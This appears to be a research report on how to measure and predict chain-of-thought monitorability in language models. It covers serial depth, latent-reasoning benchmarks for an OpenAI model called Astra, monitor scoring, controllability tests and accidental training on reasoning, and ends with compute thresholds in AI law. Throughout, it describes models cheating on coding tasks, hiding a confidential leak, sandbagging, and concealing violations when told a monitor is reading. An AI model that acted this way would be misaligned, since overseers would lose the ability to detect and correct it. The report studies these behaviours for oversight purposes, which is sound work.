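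The first two rows have the same FLOP because even an ordinary forward pass over a long text does a lot of hidden arithmetic, nearly all of it in parallel. Opaque FLOP therefore cannot replace depth, but it shows the thousandfold jump in the last two rows, which depth does not capture. Redwood considers that jump worth avoiding even if companies adopt latent reasoning. It thinks connecting deeply recurrent models could be very easy once they are built, though building them may take a lot of research.

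Opaque FLOP would make a poor fixed limit because it rises in direct proportion to the compute each model uses. If a company built an ordinary text-reasoning model ten times as large, its figure would rise tenfold, while the model's depth might not even double. The measure is more useful for spotting sudden jumps. Under the disclosure proposal, companies would report whether their agents communicate in internal states, store shared memories that way, or receive parts of one another's caches. This is the most important fact to disclose, and companies can report it without calculating anything.

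## How well depth predicts hidden reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best public test case for how closely a model's hidden reasoning ability follows its depth, because OpenAI has made a statement about its depth and outsiders have measured what it can work out without writing anything down.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The Information first reported the story on 1 September 2026 in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Hashim writes that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, also known as looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the design to Huginn, a research model that can loop 64 times, and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

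Jakub Pachocki replied within hours that "the depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A computation graph shows a model's operations and how they feed into one another, so he probably meant something close to circuit depth, but he gave no definition. He did not deny that Astra loops. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had restricted looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details about the architecture, but when Hashim's publication asked for some, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

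OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. According to the technology news site The Stack, Micah Carroll of OpenAI called this "an important decrease in monitorability". The Stack also reports that an independent review found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

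| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra loop some of its layers? | Yes | Press report, which OpenAI has not denied |
| Does OpenAI limit the looping? | Yes | Press report, and OpenAI researchers agree |
| How deep is Astra? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4 | OpenAI's statement, without a method |
| Is Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol? | Yes | OpenAI's own finding |
| How many loops does it run? | Unknown | Undisclosed |
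| What does "depth" mean here, and over how much text? | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Do its loops share a cache? | Unknown | Undisclosed |

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops for Astra. It would take four loops if Astra's stack of layers were half as deep as GPT-4's and a full pass through Astra were twice as deep as one through GPT-4.

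By OpenAI's account, Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023, yet it is clearly harder to monitor than its recent predecessor. Pachocki had written that chain-of-thought monitoring was "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI's statements alone are not enough to test either view, so the outside measurements are important.

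### Arithmetic without working

LatentMathBench tests serial reasoning fairly directly. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, devised it after pointing out that shared caches could lengthen a looped model's hidden path. Each task gives the starting values of a few variables, then a list of instructions. In one example, a, b, c and d start at 8, 9, 2 and 3. The first instruction replaces b with b − d, making it 6, and the second replaces d with a + 1, making it 9. After 18 more instructions, the model has to reply with only the final value of d. Baert checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens.

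The benchmark's main figure is the 50% horizon, roughly the list length at which a model gets half its answers right. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times GPT-4's. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, its horizon per unit of depth is at least 3.5 times GPT-4's. Baert concludes that OpenAI's depth figure, however the company defines it, "is not a good proxy for sequential reasoning ability without CoT".

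The number of instructions overstates the number of steps that must be done in sequence. In the example, only 11 of the 20 instructions affect the answer, and the longest chain among them has 8 links. A model could also skip steps. Baert found that on some long tasks with a single variable, Astra predicted the result from statistical regularities without doing all the arithmetic. Whole-number division makes this kind of prediction easier because it turns many inputs into the same small result, so a mistake early in the list often makes no difference.

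Baert therefore added two variants. One only swaps values between variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they differ. Scores fell for every model, but Astra still led the others by about a factor of three.

The swap variant allows another shortcut, because a model can combine the swaps in parallel, as in the permutation task from complexity theory. Tripling the length of the list therefore adds only one or two rounds. Mixtures of addition and exclusive-or have no equally simple shortcut, and Baert considers the one-variable version of that test the best measure of purely serial calculation. Astra's lead there is harder to attribute to a shortcut. However, the benchmark is one person's work and compares only OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

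### Questions with several hops

Another researcher tested recall with 24 prompts that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer immediately. Most were multi-hop questions, in which a model needs each fact to look up the next. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times.

Each question in one group identifies a city whose airport is named after an inventor, then asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Some questions identify the city more directly than others.

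| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but describing the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but describing Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. The researcher puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results, because the researcher made up many of the questions. But the test was informal and had no error bars, and the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance.

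The models manage far fewer hops than arithmetic steps. Baert suggests word order is probably the reason. LatentMathBench lists its instructions in the order a model must carry them out, so the model can start while it is still reading. But in the hardest airport question, the fact the model needs first, Einstein's birthplace, comes at the end.

### Time horizons

The number of hops and the length of a list are hard to relate to real work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, instead measured tasks by the time a person would need. A model's 50% no-CoT time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time when it must answer without reasoning in text. Greenblatt tested models on easy competition maths and estimated the human times by asking Claude Opus 4.5 how long a typical entrant in an American school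 maths competition would take.

Gould and colleagues extended the idea in *Think Fast* (2026) to a wide range of tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and coding. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers ran Astra on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. The model gives a short, immediate answer on 31 of them and writes a longer answer on the other six. The researchers correct each score for guessing and fit an S-shaped curve to success rates against the time humans take. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Think Fast* estimated a horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with an uncertainty range from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

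The researchers told Astra to answer in "immediate-recall mode", without planning or checking, and set its reasoning effort to low. It used no reasoning tokens. Earlier models had received a different prompt and answered each question eight times, while Astra answered each once. The researchers doubt that these differences matter much, though a better prompt could have inflated Astra's results somewhat.

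A larger problem was that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few hard questions to show where it starts to fail. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers handle this.

| Benchmarks included | Astra's estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus three imaginary ones with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, all failed | 43 minutes |
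| The same, plus ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all failed | 19 minutes |
| Only those where Astra's performance varied | 9 minutes |

The researchers estimated a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes from maths alone. *Think Fast* had forecast horizons of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail at tasks lasting many hours, but the number of such tasks to imagine is arbitrary and changes the estimate by a factor of two or more.

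Raw scores on actual tasks show that Astra's improvement in hidden reasoning is real and large, even if nobody can measure it precisely in minutes. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths, from 63% to 100% on following chains of look-ups, and from 1% to 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On sudoku it rose only from 25% to 31%. The average gain across all 37 benchmarks was 19.5 percentage points.

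### What an extra layer is worth

These tests compare whole models, which differ in much more than depth. Gould and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of depth from open models, whose layers anyone can count. They found that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. If the horizon grows as a fixed power p of the number of layers, then

1.3^p = 2, so p = log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.64

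and doubling the layers multiplies the horizon by 2^2.64, or about 6.2. This would be enough to take GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to 19. "Within a factor of two" sounds like a small change, but on this relationship it could cover most of the jump that alarmed people. OpenAI has not said how Astra's depth compares with GPT-5.5's, so the calculation shows only that such an effect is possible.

The 1.3 figure is also uncertain, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on the study and warns that the experiments with open models had several confounders. An obvious confounder is model size. Redwood Research found that depth grows roughly as the fourth root of a model's active parameters, so a model 1.3 times as deep will typically have almost three times as many of them (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). Deeper models may also have had more or better training data.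 Some of the doubling probably comes from these differences, so a company that added layers while keeping everything else fixed might gain less.

Looping may have a different effect again, because a loop reuses the same learned parameters, while an extra layer adds new ones. The same author expects an additional loop to lengthen the horizon more slowly than an equivalent set of new layers. If so, a looped model would do less hidden reasoning than its depth suggests, which is the opposite of what people feared about Astra.

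### Better prediction without more depth

Hidden reasoning can also improve when a model simply gets better at predicting text. Researchers measure prediction by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about each next token. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. A base model has been pre-trained but not trained further, and its perplexity is the usual measure of how well pre-training went.

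OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026 examines how pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect monitorability. It tracks two proxies, no-CoT capability, which is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and controllability, which is how well it can control what appears in its chain of thought. Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

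These findings partly support what Pachocki wrote in September. Three of the four influences are not architectural, and two of those act on controllability, which serial depth isn't meant to measure. A model with very little capacity for hidden reasoning could still learn to keep certain things out of its text. But OpenAI also found that some architectural changes increase hidden reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The post, from December, argues that architectural improvements can add to the effect, and asks all leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

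A correlation across models does not by itself show that hidden reasoning can grow while depth stays fixed, because adding layers also lowers perplexity. Monea and colleagues' looped design, for example, predicted better as they added passes. The clearest test would measure one model's ability to reason without a chain of thought at intervals during pre-training, because its depth would not change.

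The Astra tests include a similar experiment. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to N to the prompt as filler, and again allowed no written reasoning. With 500 numbers, accuracy on competition maths rose from 77% to about 89%. The model's parameters were unchanged, and in an ordinary transformer a few hundred extra tokens add almost nothing to serial depth, though they give the model more room to calculate in parallel. Filler didn't always help, and it lowered scores on one test of strategic reasoning. But the maths result suggests that hidden reasoning ability can change considerably at nearly constant depth, unless Astra has a hidden path that runs from token to token.

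Perplexity, an alternative to depth as a predictor of hidden reasoning, is awkward for regulators because pre-training consists of minimising it and every developer has strong commercial reasons to lower it further. A cap on depth would not restrict this source of hidden reasoning, and companies could benefit from it without trying to evade the cap.

### Why Astra does so well

Scores are lower on the stricter variants of LatentMathBench, so statistical shortcuts account for some of Astra's lead on that benchmark. But they don't explain a threefold lead on tasks designed to prevent them, and they probably don't explain the multi-hop results.

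Better pre-training could explain much more, because small gains in reliability compound over a long chain. Suppose a model gets each arithmetic step right 96% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer. It then has an even chance of completing 17 steps correctly. At 99% reliability, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, a fourfold improvement with no change in depth. Similarly, a model that recalls each of five facts with 90% reliability gets the whole chain right 59% of the time, compared with only 8% at 60% reliability. Astra does know more than GPT-5.5, or at least recalls what it knows better. Without written reasoning, it scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5.

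Monitorability also seems to be weakening more widely. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties it depends on are declining in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, some faster than the institute expected. This wider decline makes an explanation specific to Astra's architecture less necessary, but does not rule one out.

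Looping might help in a way that a depth figure doesn't capture. Suppose an ordinary model stores facts about rivers in its early layers, but works out which river it needs only in a later layer. It can't then go back and look up the facts. A looped model runs through the same layers again, so it can look them up on the next pass. A model with 32 layers that loops twice could therefore do better on multi-hop questions than an ordinary model with 64 layers, although the two have about the same depth. The researcher who ran the multi-hop tests takes this idea more seriously after seeing the results. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests instead that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing parameters limits what it can compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this with Astra, but researchers could train a looped and an unlooped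 model of the same depth on the same data and compare them.

Undisclosed cache sharing would also explain the results, because it would let hidden reasoning continue from token to token. There is no direct evidence that Astra does this, and if it did, Pachocki's reassurance would be seriously misleading. The filler experiment is weak evidence against it. If filler lengthened the hidden chain, it should help most on strictly serial tasks. But on a hashing test, which the researchers list as needing serial reasoning, 500 filler numbers added only about 4 points to a score of 20%, much less than they added on maths.

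Better pre-training probably explains much of Astra's improvement, and looping some of it, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI could find out fairly easily by running Astra's tests at several loop counts and comparing it with an unlooped model of similar perplexity. In any case, someone who knew only that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's would not have predicted a sevenfold longer arithmetic horizon.

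### How low a limit would have to be

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating a moderate depth as reassuring. He reports that the circuit complexity experts he asked agreed that a limit on depth helps only if it is "*very low*". He argues that the limit is "a fake bound" if a model can go through hundreds of layers between written tokens.

A route-finding problem shows why. The task is to decide whether someone can get from one place to another in a network of 10,000 places connected by one-way streets. A route may run through thousands of streets, but a circuit can check whether one exists in around 210 steps. It works out which pairs of places are connected by at most two streets, then by at most four, then by eight, and after 14 rounds it has covered every possible route. Each round takes about 15 steps, because the circuit checks 10,000 possible halfway points for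 every pair in parallel and then combines the answers. Even Gemma 3 1B, a small and shallow model, has an NLS depth of nearly 2,000.

Depth alone therefore can't rule out that a current model solves such a problem without writing out its reasoning. The theorems about shallow circuits can't rule it out either, because they concern inputs of unlimited size. Training may never produce a circuit like this one, however, and current models do poorly on puzzles such as sudoku, which suggests that they use their depth far less well than theory allows.

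Fabien Roger set a much higher threshold. He proposed that a model still relies primarily on text if no hidden path is longer than 100,000 serial operations. He estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model could loop that pass 250 times and still qualify. His figures and Redwood Research's come from different ways of counting, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between Roger and Irving. They disagree about how much a few hundred layers can accomplish. The Astra results favour Irving's caution, because a large change in ability came with a change in depth of at most a factor of two, which would not matter under Roger's threshold.

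This objection does little to weaken Redwood Research's case for depth, because the claim is more modest. Redwood Research argues that depth separates today's models from latent-reasoning designs, which could be more than a hundred times as deep, without arguing that models below some depth are safe. It concedes that looped models are less clearly separated, but still expects depth to be a decent guide to how worrying a particular looped model is.

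The claim about separation is the stronger of the two. Better training can increase hidden reasoning ability several times over at similar depth, which is enough to outweigh a twofold difference in depth between two models but much less likely to outweigh a thousandfold one. The evidence at such depths is still mostly theoretical, though, because developers have tried these designs only in small models, some of which benefited little from the extra steps.

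Serial depth can show that a model must write down some of its reasoning on a specific task, but only if someone establishes that the task needs more dependent steps than the model's hidden paths allow. Otherwise, a low depth figure is a reason to expect less hidden reasoning than in a much deeper design. To find out how much hidden reasoning there is, a regulator has to test the finished model.

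## Other measures of monitorability and what happens under pressure

Once a model exists, researchers can test whether a reader can tell from its text what it is doing. This is a much closer measure of monitorability than serial depth. But the results depend on the choice of tasks and reader, and training can change them, sometimes without the developer intending it.

### Marking the monitor's answers

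The most developed set of tests comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's actions. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons honestly in French and the monitor reads only English, monitorability is low even though all the information is in the reasoning.

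To mark the monitor's answers, researchers need to know the right ones, and it is usually hard to establish why a model did something. Guan and colleagues use three types of test in which they can work it out:

- **Intervention tests** change one thing in the prompt. For example, researchers add a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then chooses D much more often, the hint must be the reason, and the monitor should find signs of it in the text.
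- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions. In one, the model works out the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from how far it travels before it decays. Experts listed three valid methods. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to see one of them in its reasoning.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result gives the behaviour away. A model that passes every check on an impossible coding task must have cheated, and the monitor has to say whether it did.

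The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor catches) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it correctly leaves alone). Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks. The monitor catches 80 of these and wrongly accuses the model on 90 of the 900 honest ones. Its rates are 80% and 90%, so

g-mean² = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 90% of the tasks, compared with this one's 89%, but its g-mean² would be zero. A coin toss would score 0.25. The score also doesn't depend on how often the model cheats, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. But it gives missed cheating and false alarms equal weight. A monitor that caught 90% of the cheating and cleared 80% of the honest work would also score 0.72, although it would miss half as much cheating as this one.

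Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen D without the hint. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time by guessing. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of the time. Researchers see only the 25% and the 85%. From these they can be sure that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers, so they give a monitor that flags 60 a perfect sensitivity score. The hint actually caused 80 of the 85, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a perfect score. Guan and colleagues advise choosing tasks where the model rarely gives the hinted answer unprompted, which makes this gap smaller.

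### What the tests have found

In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, so a developer could often get much better monitorability by replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model would be slightly less capable, a loss the researchers call a "monitorability tax", and would use more computing power overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor its new reasoning also helped.

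Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two large OpenAI training runs. Monitoring failed most clearly on tasks where the model lacked a tool or some information it needed and pretended to have finished anyway. Such a lie takes little thought, so the model doesn't need to write anything that would reveal it.

OpenAI later used the same tests to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought.

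Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions. Part of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But on one task that involved leaking confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid the leak less skilfully, although it intended to hide it just as much. On the impossible coding tasks, it scored higher because the monitor wrongly accused Sol more often. A regulator who saw only the scores would have counted all three differences as progress.

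A score can also change by chance. During one training run, a model seemed to become less monitorable on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test was measuring random variation. They now use 60% of the samples for each problem to decide whether the intervention had a real effect, and the rest to calculate the score. With this change, too few problems qualify late in the run for them to report a score.

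Other developers have started to use the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because that model's full chain of thought is available. Guan and colleagues had to leave out several Gemini and Claude models because outsiders could see only summaries of their reasoning. They used GPT-5 Thinking as their usual monitor, while OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol for Astra, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. A regulator who wanted comparable scores would have to specify the monitor and get access to the raw chains of thought.

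It would also have to consider whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating, but asking it to be more monitorable improved nothing. Astra therefore doesn't seem able to raise its score on request, but its chain of thought could reveal more in a test than elsewhere. In another experiment, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought substantially lowered the share of violations that monitor caught. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught all of them.

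One result supports the reasoning behind using serial depth as a proxy. OpenAI gave Astra coding work and told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem at the same time. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems, and a monitor with access to everything always noticed. Astra seems able to evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without much written reasoning, as the necessity argument predicts.

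### Whether a model can control what it writes

Controllability matters because a model that can control its chain of thought on request might also do so to evade a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

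The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on the controllability test. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the score. One open model's score fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, and proposed the test as an early warning.

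Astra's results came six months later:

| Model | OpenAI's test | UK AI Security Institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% |

OpenAI's figures cover only chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer ones are harder to control. The institute ran its own version of the test and got three times OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a limit of, say, 30% would mean little unless it specified the test. But both tests found a large increase.

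OpenAI is still investigating the cause but is quite confident that it was not a change in architecture. It found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. If OpenAI is right about the architecture, no one could have foreseen this change from a measure of serial depth.

Controllability is itself a proxy, since a model that can write its reasoning in lowercase can't necessarily hide a plan. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that low scores partly reflect a habit, so they can understate how much control a model has. Two of the open models they studied almost always began their reasoning with "Okay", and rarely obeyed a formatting instruction after that. When the researchers blocked the usual opening words, one model's average compliance rose from 8% to 25%. Also adding an example of compliant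 reasoning to the prompt raised it to 49%.

They also compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models. On a process test with physics problems, models that were better at adding material or changing the style of their reasoning tended to be more monitorable (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74). Models that were better at leaving things out tended to be less monitorable (−0.37 and −0.55). The pattern was weaker or absent on other tests, and 12 models are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, it makes sense to report the ability to leave things out separately from the other skills, as Van Deventer and colleagues recommend, because an average could hide a change in the skill that matters most for concealment.

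A developer could probably improve its score by teaching a model to ignore formatting instructions while it reasons. The model's reasoning would look less controllable, but the model might be just as able to leave out something incriminating.

### Requiring text to be readable

Redwood Research's definition of depth does not require a model's reasoning to stay in clear English, partly because such a rule would reward companies for training models to make their reasoning look clean. That training could make the reasoning less honest, or make a loss of honesty harder to notice.

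Redwood Research acknowledges a reasonable counterargument. If models drift away from English by accident or under mild pressure, a small push back towards English might keep the text readable without making it misleading. A stricter rule could require good evidence that the text accurately represents the model's thinking. But Redwood knows of no training method that would guarantee this, and assessors would have to make judgements that companies could easily dispute.

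Monitorability tests already deal with part of the problem. Strange wording should lower g-mean² only when it stops a monitor from identifying what the model is doing, so the developer has no reason to tidy up wording that is merely ugly.

Another option is a paraphrase test. A second system rewrites the model's reasoning every few steps, keeping only what a person could understand, and the model continues from the new version. If the model performs and behaves as before, it probably doesn't rely on information hidden in the wording.

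However, a model that used hidden information only on rare, high-stakes occasions could pass the paraphrase test. A weak paraphraser may also miss something important, while a very capable one might itself be misaligned and cooperate with the model. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Redwood cites a study in which rewording reasoning moderately reduced performance, for example by removing words that expressed doubt. A developer could also train a model to pass even though the meaning of its text had little to do with its actual reasoning.

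Redwood Research wants companies to measure paraphrase invariance but keeps it out of the definition of depth because nobody can know the result before training. It gives the same reason for not replacing depth with tests of what a model can do without written reasoning. Those tests also lack a standard method for bringing out a model's full abilities. A model may hide or fail to show an ability if testers put in too little effort, but too much extra training may give it an ability it didn't have.

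### Training on the reasoning itself

Penalising a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning can make the cheating harder to detect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model with a penalty for reasoning that a monitor identified as cheating. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but no longer wrote that it intended to. The measured rate of cheating fell much further than the real one, and the developer lost the evidence that had revealed the problem.

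Many developers therefore try to reward only a model's actions and final answers, but this doesn't fully protect the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) showed that a model trained to give acceptable-looking answers may also start to produce acceptable-looking reasoning. One cause is that the habit spreads from the answers to the reasoning. Another is that innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper also found that changes to the training procedure could reduce the effect.

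Guan and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect this sort of damage. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its monitorability fell sharply. They penalised another for mentioning three topics, and its monitorability fell slightly on only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in training. The tests may therefore detect broad damage but miss damage confined to topics they don't cover.

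This limitation became important in 2026, when OpenAI discovered through an automated search of past training runs that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, two "mini" models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported "no clear reductions in CoT monitorability", but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

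OpenAI's main evidence was that letting graders see the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the rewards they gave, and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that the accident would otherwise have caused. But it describes how a constant score could hide serious damage.

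Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected training attempts, and the grader had marked it down only there. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty would have applied to

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of them, or 15 in a million. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a slip in the multiplication.) That sounds negligible, but the review suggests that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. Fifteen millionths of that is 150 million tokens, which might be enough to teach a model to stop mentioning such goals. Its monitorability score could stay the same, because nothing else about its reasoning would have changed.

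Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of this sort of suppression at 3%. Even if it happened, a monitor would probably still notice the model trying to do something harmful. The developer would mainly lose evidence that the model had bad goals.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. These accidents are good evidence that a company's promise not to train on reasoning needs checking, even if the company is sincere. Even keeping the promise may not be enough. Redwood considers it very plausible that spillover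 from training on answers, or training on text from earlier models, does more damage than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

Some researchers want to train models to be monitorable. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes ways to do this after pre-training and uses a score based on the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, much like g-mean². OpenAI is also investigating training that encourages monitorability without encouraging concealment. If such methods work, they improve monitorability itself. But a high score is weaker evidence of monitorability if the model was trained on similar tests, so assessors would need tests that the developer had never used in training.

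### Close to the target or fixed in advance

Apart from depth, every measure in the table requires a model that is at least partly trained.

| Measure | What researchers check | How it could improve without better oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | The longest hidden path in the design | The developer relabels hidden steps as readable |
| No-CoT capability | What the model can do without written reasoning | The model doesn't try its hardest |
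| Controllability | Whether the model obeys instructions about its reasoning | The model learns to ignore formatting instructions |
| Legibility | Whether the text reads as clear language | The developer trains the text to look clean |
| Paraphrase invariance | Whether the model copes with reworded reasoning | The model uses hidden information only in rare cases |
| Monitorability | Whether a monitor can identify specified behaviour | The model stops revealing things the tests don't cover |

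Measures close to the target are harder to standardise because somebody has to choose the tasks, the monitor and the prompts, and each choice can change the result. Training can also make them unreliable more easily. If a company needed a certain monitorability score to release a model, it could keep adjusting the training until the model passed, but only some of those adjustments would make the model easier to oversee.

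Ordinary training doesn't change a model's depth, which protects the measure from this kind of gaming but also prevents it from showing when training damages the text. It would not have revealed the accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic or, if OpenAI is right about the cause, the rise in Astra's controllability.

Depth can therefore help a company decide whether to build a model with a new architecture before it has spent the money, but deciding whether to release the model requires evidence from the model itself. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further declines in monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour extends to new situations. Enforcing that limit depends on tests of finished models, and the limit gives OpenAI a stronger reason to want those tests to go well.

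## Training compute thresholds in AI law

AI law already uses training compute, the total arithmetic (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy for the risk of large-scale harm, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. In the European Union and several American states, a developer takes on extra duties when a model's training compute passes a threshold. Regulators can't measure the risk directly, and they want to know which models to examine before the public can use them.

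### The rules in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The term means roughly that the model is as capable as the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The threshold can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both errors. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider may argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced models in capability or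 impact.

Commission guidance, which does not bind the courts, adds two figures. A model that can generate text, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidance, reports that the draft had suggested 10²² only months earlier. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute.

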